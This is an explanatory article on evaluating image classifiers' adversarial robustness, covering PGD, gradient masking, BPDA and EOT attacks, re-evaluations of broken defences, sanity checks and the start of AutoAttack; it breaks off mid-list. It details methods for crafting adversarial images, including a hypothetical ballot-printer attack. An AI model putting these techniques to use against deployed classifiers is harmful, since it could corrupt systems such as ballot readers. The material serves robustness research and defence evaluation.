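# Measuring the Adversarial Robustness of Image Classifiers: White-Box Attacks and Public Leaderboards

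## What robust accuracy is and how an attack measures it

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes the colour values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or the digit 7. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers have known of this effect in deep networks since 2013, and a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a method for producing it with little computation. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that no alteration within a stated size limit can make it return a wrong label.

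Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy also requires the model to be right on every image close to each test image, and there are far too many of those to try. Researchers therefore attack the model by searching for nearby images that it misclassifies, then count the test images for which the attack finds no error. Published robustness scores and the public leaderboards that rank them are mostly based on these counts, so a weak attack tends to give a higher score than a strong one.

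### The threat model and the two accuracies

A robustness figure is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides threat models into these three parts. In the evaluations covered here, the attacker wants any wrong label and knows the whole model. The attacker may make only small changes to the image, so the threat model must also define which changes count as small.

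Write an image as a vector $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one per colour value. CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs on which most of this research runs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $x$ has 3,072 entries. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of the same shape, subject to one of two limits:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon .$$

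Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, every colour value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the best-known leaderboard, sets $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight levels of brightness. Whether eight is the right number is disputed, as discussed with the top-ranked model.

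Each of the two CIFAR-10 limits allows some changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. The $\ell_2$ limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the most that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. Scores under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

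Let $f(x)_c$ be the model's score for class $c$, $y$ the true label and $\Delta$ the set of permitted changes. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \arg\max_c f(x_i)_c = y_i\},$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\}.$$

All the difficulty sits in the words "for every". Making no change is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

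### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 1)$ and constant $-0.6$ labels an input $x$ "cat" when the score $w\cdot x - 0.6$ is positive. For an "image" of three numbers, $x = (0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.3)$, the score is $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.1$, so the label is "cat", with a margin of 0.1.

An attacker with $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$ wants to push the score below zero. The best plan is to lower each value with a positive weight and raise each value with a negative weight, always by the full $\varepsilon$. The score then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, a result that Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) derive in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Here the fall is $0.0314 \times 4 \approx 0.125$, more than the original score of 0.1. The altered image is roughly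 $(0.469,\ 0.631,\ 0.269)$ and its score is about $-0.025$, so the label flips.

Whether the label flips depends heavily on the direction of the change. The attacker could move each of the three values up or down by $\varepsilon$, which gives eight combinations, and exactly one of them flips the label. The next best combinations leave the score at about 0.037. This is why a model can classify an image correctly under random noise but misclassify it after a deliberate change of the same size.

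With three inputs, the attack barely succeeds. Real images have thousands, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an attack can shift the classifier's output further as the number of inputs grows, even when the budget per input stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the attacked ones at a budget of 0.25.

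For a linear model, this calculation also proves whether any attack within the budget can succeed, because no other allowed change could move the score further. No attack can change the toy image's classification at 6/255, but one can at 7/255.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Deep networks lack this convenience. Most contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with network size. The networks it checked, for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each.

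Robust accuracy can be computed exactly for some models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this with a solver. Many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every perturbation within the budget, so the solver can ignore the other case. For one classifier of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images at $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.1 and proved that none exist for the rest. The classifier's robust accuracy at that budget is therefore exactly 95.62%. Croce and colleagues judge that such methods do not scale to large enough models, and their leaderboard does not use them.

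What one can get for a large network is a bracket:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

An attack searches for a permitted change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered image. If the attack fails, the model may be robust on that image or the search may have been poor. Accuracy under attack counts both cases as correct, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

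The lower bound on robust accuracy comes from certificates, which are proofs about single images. A certification method computes a limit on how far the classifier's scores can move under any permitted change to the image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, counts an image as certified only when the true class is guaranteed to score higher than every other class. These limits are cautious, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. Papers on certified training, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), report both this lower bound and the upper bound from attacks.

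The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very narrow for models trained with certification in mind. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 model with 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 35.4% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, but its clean accuracy is only 48.9%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that a different family of methods, which limits how fast the network's output can change, achieves the highest certified accuracy at this budget. For models trained without certification in mind, certified accuracy is often far too low to be informative, so Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks alone.

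An image that survives an attack may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also stress this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Such misses occur in practice, as the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples that a strong gradient-based attack had missed.

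### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss function $L$, which is small when the model gives the true label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The procedure for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is as follows.

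1. Start from a random point in the permitted box around the image, by adding to each colour value a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value its sign tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
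4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a set number of steps, then check the label.
6. Restart from a new random point and do it all again. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

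The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. It is exact for a linear classifier, but when the loss is curved, the step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction, so iterative attacks take many small steps instead.

The toy classifier shows how the number of steps affects the result. With no random start and $\alpha = 2/255$, each step lowers the score by $4 \times 2/255 \approx 0.031$, so it goes from 0.1 to 0.069, 0.037, 0.006 and then $-0.025$. The label flips at the fourth step, so someone who stopped after three would have recorded the image as robust. A fifth step would change nothing, because the projection would return every value to the limit.

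The same thing happens at full scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that made PGD the standard, attacked their own two hardened models with varying effort:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
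| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | – |

Each column uses the same model and test set and varies only how long the attacker searches. The lowest number in a column is the best estimate of robust accuracy, but the true value may be lower.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD gets close to the lowest accuracy an attack could reach. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend a simpler check, which is to double the number of steps and see whether more images are misclassified. They report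 that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps. Evaluations with few steps and restarts are still common, though. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps and three restarts on a small network, and reported that the loss had levelled off by then. The section on AutoAttack covers a later version of PGD that sets its own step size.

### Training on the attack

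The hardened models in that table came from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a single problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. The trainer runs PGD on a batch of images (seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10), adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient of the loss at the worst-case change as the gradient of the inner maximum. Networks with ReLUs do not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the training loss still fell steadily. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%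 for the same CIFAR-10 architecture. It also does not guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can miss an adversarial example that lies within the permitted box around an image. If the loss is flat around the image, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. If the loss is jagged, the gradient leads to a nearby local maximum and PGD gets stuck there. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking: the model has no useful gradients, yet adversarial examples remain close by. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes masking from real robustness geometrically. Real robustness moves the boundary between labels further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary in place and turns the gradient away from it.

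Multiplying the toy classifier's weights and constant by a million can hide its weakness from PGD. Every prediction stays the same, and the altered image still fools it. But the original image now scores 100,000, so the model's probability for the wrong label is $e^{-100{,}000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, PGD takes steps of length zero, and a careless evaluation reports the image as robust. A random start helps only if it lands among the fooling points, which fill about 1/180 of this three-dimensional box. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide it out. Real defences have masked their gradients in much the same way, by accident or design; *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives saturated outputs as its example of how masking arises.

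Adversarial training can itself produce a jagged loss surface. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an ImageNet network trained only on single-step attacks. The network's loss curved so sharply near each image that one gradient was a poor guide to the rest of the box. A single-step attack computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack transferred from a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. When an attack does better without the model's own gradients, it is a reliable sign that something is wrong with them. Training on PGD seems to avoid the problem. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) plots a loss surface that is convoluted after FGSM training and smooth after PGD training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking caused by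 a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds.

### Why the attacker sees everything

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the weights and can compute gradients through the whole model. Few real attackers are so lucky, and the assumption can look unfair to the defence. Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography: a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. (Random numbers drawn afresh for each image can qualify as such a secret.)

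White-box access also improves the measurement. Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change, regardless of what the attacker knows. Weights and gradients are the best tools for finding the worst change, so an evaluator who doesn't use them gets a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, meaning one that uses only the model's outputs. However, a model can withstand all black-box attacks and still fail against a white-box one.

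Keeping a model secret also protects it less than it seems to. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an attack on digit classifiers trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which kept the models' inner workings hidden. The attack sent each service 800 queries, fitted a simple substitute model to the outputs, and used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 to compute adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of these examples, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

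## The nine ICLR 2018 defences and gradient masking

By the end of 2017, researchers usually tested new defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and several recent defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues investigated how much of this apparent robustness was due to gradient masking. They looked at the 13 defence papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and selected the nine whose claims of white-box robustness were not backed by a mathematical proof. One of the nine proposed a detector of adversarial examples, which its designers had not meant as a defence.

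"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked each of the nine defences under the threat model its designers had chosen, so a successful attack directly contradicted the published claim. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

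| Defence | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | $\ell_2$ 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
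| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 76.7% at half this budget | 0% (0.1% after a correction) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | $\ell_2$ 0.005 | over 95%, with no limit on the change | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
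| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

A budget of 0.031 is 8/256, which is practically the same as the usual 8/255. The two $\ell_2$ budgets use their own normalized scales, so they can't be compared with RobustBench's 0.5. For input transformations, the study's summary table gives a budget of 0.005, but its text gives 0.01, which matches the original claim. The rows also can't be used to rank the defences, because MNIST digits are much easier to defend than ImageNet photographs.

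### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of $l$ zeros and ones, in which entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour that makes networks easy to attack. But each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at $k/l$ and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

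The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent could not work on such a model, so they wrote their own attack, which searched over the encoded values. The model was 50% accurate under this attack, and a version adversarially trained against it was 80% accurate.

Athalye and colleagues instead used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the model, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of the components together from the last to the first. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and swaps the troublesome component for a smooth stand-in on the backward pass only. Let $q$ be that component, $s$ a differentiable function with $s(x) \approx q(x)$, and $L(u)$ the loss of the rest of the model on input $u$. Then

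$$\nabla_x L(q(x)) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=q(x)},$$

where $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of $s$. Many defences only clean up the image, so $q(x) \approx x$ and the stand-in can be the identity function. $J_s$ then drops out, and the attacker simply computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one.

Input quantization is a simple example. Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the image reaches the toy classifier from the previous section, which has weights $(2, -1, 1)$ and constant $-0.6$. The values of the image $(0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.3)$ are already multiples of 0.05, so its score is still 0.1 and its label is still "cat". The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point, even if that point is chosen at random.

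With the identity as stand-in, the attacker gets the gradient $(2, -1, 1)$ for the score and so lowers the first and third values and raises the second, by 2/255 per step:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.600, 0.300) | (0.50, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.492, 0.608, 0.292) | (0.50, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.484, 0.616, 0.284) | (0.50, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.1 |
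| 3 | (0.476, 0.624, 0.276) | (0.50, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.469, 0.631, 0.269) | (0.45, 0.65, 0.25) | −0.1 |

The first three steps have no visible effect. At the fourth, all three values cross a rounding threshold and the label flips. Rounding helps the attacker here, because the same change moves the undefended score only to −0.025. If the defence rounded to multiples of 0.1 instead, no change within 8/255 could reach a threshold. BPDA would then fail because this particular image would be truly robust.

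For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$ on the backward pass and kept the real encoding on the forward pass. Accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Using a substitute on both passes was many times less effective here and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Athalye and colleagues used a much simpler attack against the detector, which relied on distances to nearest neighbours that gradient descent could not optimize properly. They ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

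### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed enlarging each 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 and placing it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. In a test with only four positions, adversarial examples from iterative attacks transferred poorly between positions.

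The designers' strongest attack worked on a small fixed set of these patterns at once and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye had developed earlier with other co-authors, does not need to cover them all. It looks for a change that works on average over the defence's random choices, and it uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

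$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x)).$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of transformations, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are fresh samples from it at every step. Fresh samples keep the image from overfitting to a few fixed transformations, the way a model can overfit to a small training set. The attack brought accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image in all ten trials.

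The input-transformation defence offered several ways of processing an image. EOT alone handled random cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function handled JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. Two further methods rebuilt the image, one from randomly chosen pixels and the other from patches of clean images. Both were random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them combined EOT and BPDA.

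### Vanishing and exploding gradients, and reparameterization

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so if a defence runs a long loop before it classifies, the product has many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) built such a loop in *Defense-GAN*. They trained a generator $G$, a network that turns a short random vector $z$ into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image $x$, the defence uses many steps of gradient descent to find the $z$ whose picture is closest to $x$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. The generator has learned only clean digits, so $G(z)$ should not reproduce adversarial changes. An attacker who differentiates through the whole search gets useless gradients, so the designers' own attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the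 size of the change.

Reparameterization avoids the loop. If the defence is $f(g(x))$, with $g$ the search, the attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$ for a differentiable $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The generator itself is such an $h$, as long as the search is perfect. The attacker then looks for a generated picture close to the original image that the classifier gets wrong, by minimizing

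$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier errs and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues succeeded on every digit this way, with an average distortion of 0.0027, against 0.0019 for a classifier with no defence.

That result defeats an idealized Defense-GAN. The real search is imperfect and moves these pictures to slightly different ones, which the classifier then labels correctly. Against the defence as built, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and reduced accuracy to 55%, the only partial break in the study. It is odd to credit a defence with robustness that comes from its search working badly, but 55% was their best upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

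Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) based *PixelDefend* on nearly the same idea, with a different generative model, and they also considered an attack through the full loop impractical. BPDA, using the identity function for the backward pass, cut the defence's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%.

### The error in the attack on stochastic activation pruning

One of the six complete breaks was based on a mistake. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) set randomly chosen activations (the intermediate values in a network) to zero during each run. They kept larger activations more often and scaled up those that remained. Each layer makes $r$ random draws, and an activation with probability $p$ of being picked in each draw is kept with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. They set $r$ to the layer's width and averaged the outputs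 of many runs.

Athalye and colleagues had written their own version of the defence and left out the averaging. They then had to double $r$ to get clean accuracy back up to about 83%, which weakened the defence because the network kept more of its activations. Dhillon, a designer of the defence, and Carlini, the attacker who had made the mistake, reported the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the targeted wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

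Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples made on the unpruned network, and 70% of these worked, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues' original results had already shown this pattern: at a budget of 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 76.7% under attacks computed on the pruned network but 50.8% under attacks computed on the unpruned one. The new attack therefore ran the pruned network forwards and took its gradients from the unpruned network, which is BPDA again. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031.

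The original verdict on the defence was therefore right, but for two years the published evidence for it was wrong, because the 2018 adversarial examples, though real, fooled the wrong model. Carlini and colleagues mention that re-implementing the ICLR defences took five times as long as attacking them, and only four of the nine had come with complete code. Dhillon and Carlini warn against treating BPDA as a cure-all, since it uses an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse if used without care.

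### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training adds nothing to the classifier that could break its gradients. The model is an ordinary network at test time, so standard PGD works on it and finds adversarial examples for roughly half the images. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 47%, no lower than Mądry and colleagues had already published. They also noted that the original evaluation had included every test for obfuscated gradients that their own paper proposed.

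The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, trains one model on adversarial examples made on another. It held up partly because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only the low accuracy they measured, 16% at a budget of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at that budget.

Combining adversarial training with one of the broken defences did not improve robustness. PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained network no extra protection. Thermometer encoding lowered accuracy under attack to 30%, from about 50% with adversarial training alone, because the network had been trained only against the designers' weak attack. Researchers had also found adversarial training hard to carry out on ImageNet, and training on $\ell_\infty$ changes gave only limited protection against other kinds.

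Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, soon used existing techniques, including the new attacks, to reduce the accuracy of both white-box defences from that year's main computer-vision conference to 0%.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye and Mądry, responded with a guide to testing defences that turns the common failures into a checklist. The most serious items are to state a precise threat model, attack the complete defence with an adaptive attack (one designed for that defence), release code and trained models, and report clean accuracy. Other items, such as averaging over randomness or trying BPDA, apply only to some defences. Researchers should also count each image as robust only if every attack on it fails. Once a later attack has lowered a defence's accuracy, other papers should quote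 the lower figure.

The sanity tests matter most for reading published scores. Each checks a measurement against a property that must hold for any classifier, so a violation means the attack is faulty.

An attack with an unlimited budget must bring accuracy to zero. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right for at most a tenth of CIFAR-10. An attacker who can change each value by up to 1 can replace the image with a real one from another class. If the attack still fails on some images at that budget, its search has got stuck.

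Every change allowed at a perturbation budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an adversarial example found at the smaller budget still counts at the larger one. True robust accuracy therefore cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured robust accuracy does rise, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget.

**White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks.** An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse suggests gradient masking, as it did for the ImageNet network in the previous section. Thermometer encoding failed this test in the paper that introduced it, where adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks on individual images as well as on average, since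 a white-box attack that does well on average may still miss images that the black-box attack fools. The test can miss masking in randomized models, because black-box attacks that estimate gradients from outputs also do badly against them.

An attack should run until more steps no longer lower the model's accuracy. Otherwise, the score depends on where the evaluator stopped. Almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, and Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack ten times slower doesn't make a model more robust. The number of steps needed varies widely, and the guide cites a case that took a million.

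A related test checks whether iterative attacks beat single-step ones, as they should. Even so, the failure of a single-step attack is not reliable evidence of robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* examined a network trained on single-step attacks at 16/255. The network classified 71% of clean images correctly and 88.5% of images after a single-step attack, so the attack had made them easier to classify. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%.

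### The tests at work on ballot images

In June 2025 these tests revealed gradient masking in models with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Their hypothetical attacker is a ballot printer who adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that the machine reads it as a vote. White-box access is plausible because US voting guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. None of the six models is used in real voting machines.

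They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at budgets up to 255/255. At that budget the attacker can turn any image into any other. Some of the results, with two losses for the attack to maximize:

| Model and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
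| | score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | score difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

When attacks use cross-entropy, the usual loss, the first model appears to withstand an attacker who can swap an empty bubble for a full one. As the budget grows, the second model gets more robust and the third model's accuracy climbs from 0% back to 45.3%. The first model also fails the single-step test, since at the full budget FGSM brought its accuracy to 0%, while APGD, PGD and another iterative attack all left it at 100%.

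The gradient vanished because the software rounded a very small probability to zero. For one filled mark, the ResNet gave the two classes scores of 49.218 and −48.582, which put the probability of the wrong class at about $3\times10^{-43}$, too small for the software's 32-bit numbers. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here $(1, 0) - (1, 0)$, so backpropagation gave a zero gradient at every layer back to the image. A similar mark with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 kept a usable gradient. The toy classifier with its weights multiplied by a million failed in the same way, but these networks had become that confident through normal training.

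Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by having it work directly on the difference between the two scores, without converting them to probabilities. Every model then fell to 0% at the full budget. VGG-16 scored 100% at 4/255 with either loss, so the absurd rise at the far end of its curve had not distorted its result for small changes. The second ResNet's score at 4/255 fell from 16.8% to 0%, so its original result for small changes had been distorted.

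A model can also pass the tests with a misleading score. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* calls the tests crude and mostly binary, and one defence in its comparison, Feature Scatter, shows the problem. Its accuracy fell to 0% under an unlimited budget and from 67.5% to 61.5% when the budget was doubled from 8/255, and a black-box attack at 8/255 lowered accuracy by only half a point more than PGD. But AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks described in the next section, lowered its accuracy to 39%. Carlini and colleagues had put "do not mindlessly follow this list" at the top of their checklist, and a 2020 study broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had nearly all tested them with adaptive attacks. Later researchers tried to check attacks automatically, with a test that plants adversarial examples for an attack to find.

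## AutoAttack: one fixed attack for every model

Under the 2019 checklist, the people who built a defence also evaluated it. They chose the attack, its step size, its loss and its number of steps, and a poor choice of any of these raised their own score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could get a wrong result. They blamed the lack of a test that works without retuning for every new defence, so they built AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model.

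An experiment in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) changed a model's measured accuracy by almost 88 points using two settings unrelated to its robustness. Pang and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 network with a new loss and claimed 31.4% accuracy at 8/255. Croce and Hein attacked it with PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss and measured 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the network's outputs by a million, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. With a larger step size as well, accuracy fell to 2.5%.

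### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, regardless of the number of steps or the attack's progress. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running more steps helps little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the permitted box, then takes smaller ones to refine the best point found so far. The user sets only the total number of steps, $N$.

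1. Set the step size $\eta$ to $2\varepsilon$, which is wide enough to cross the whole box in one move.
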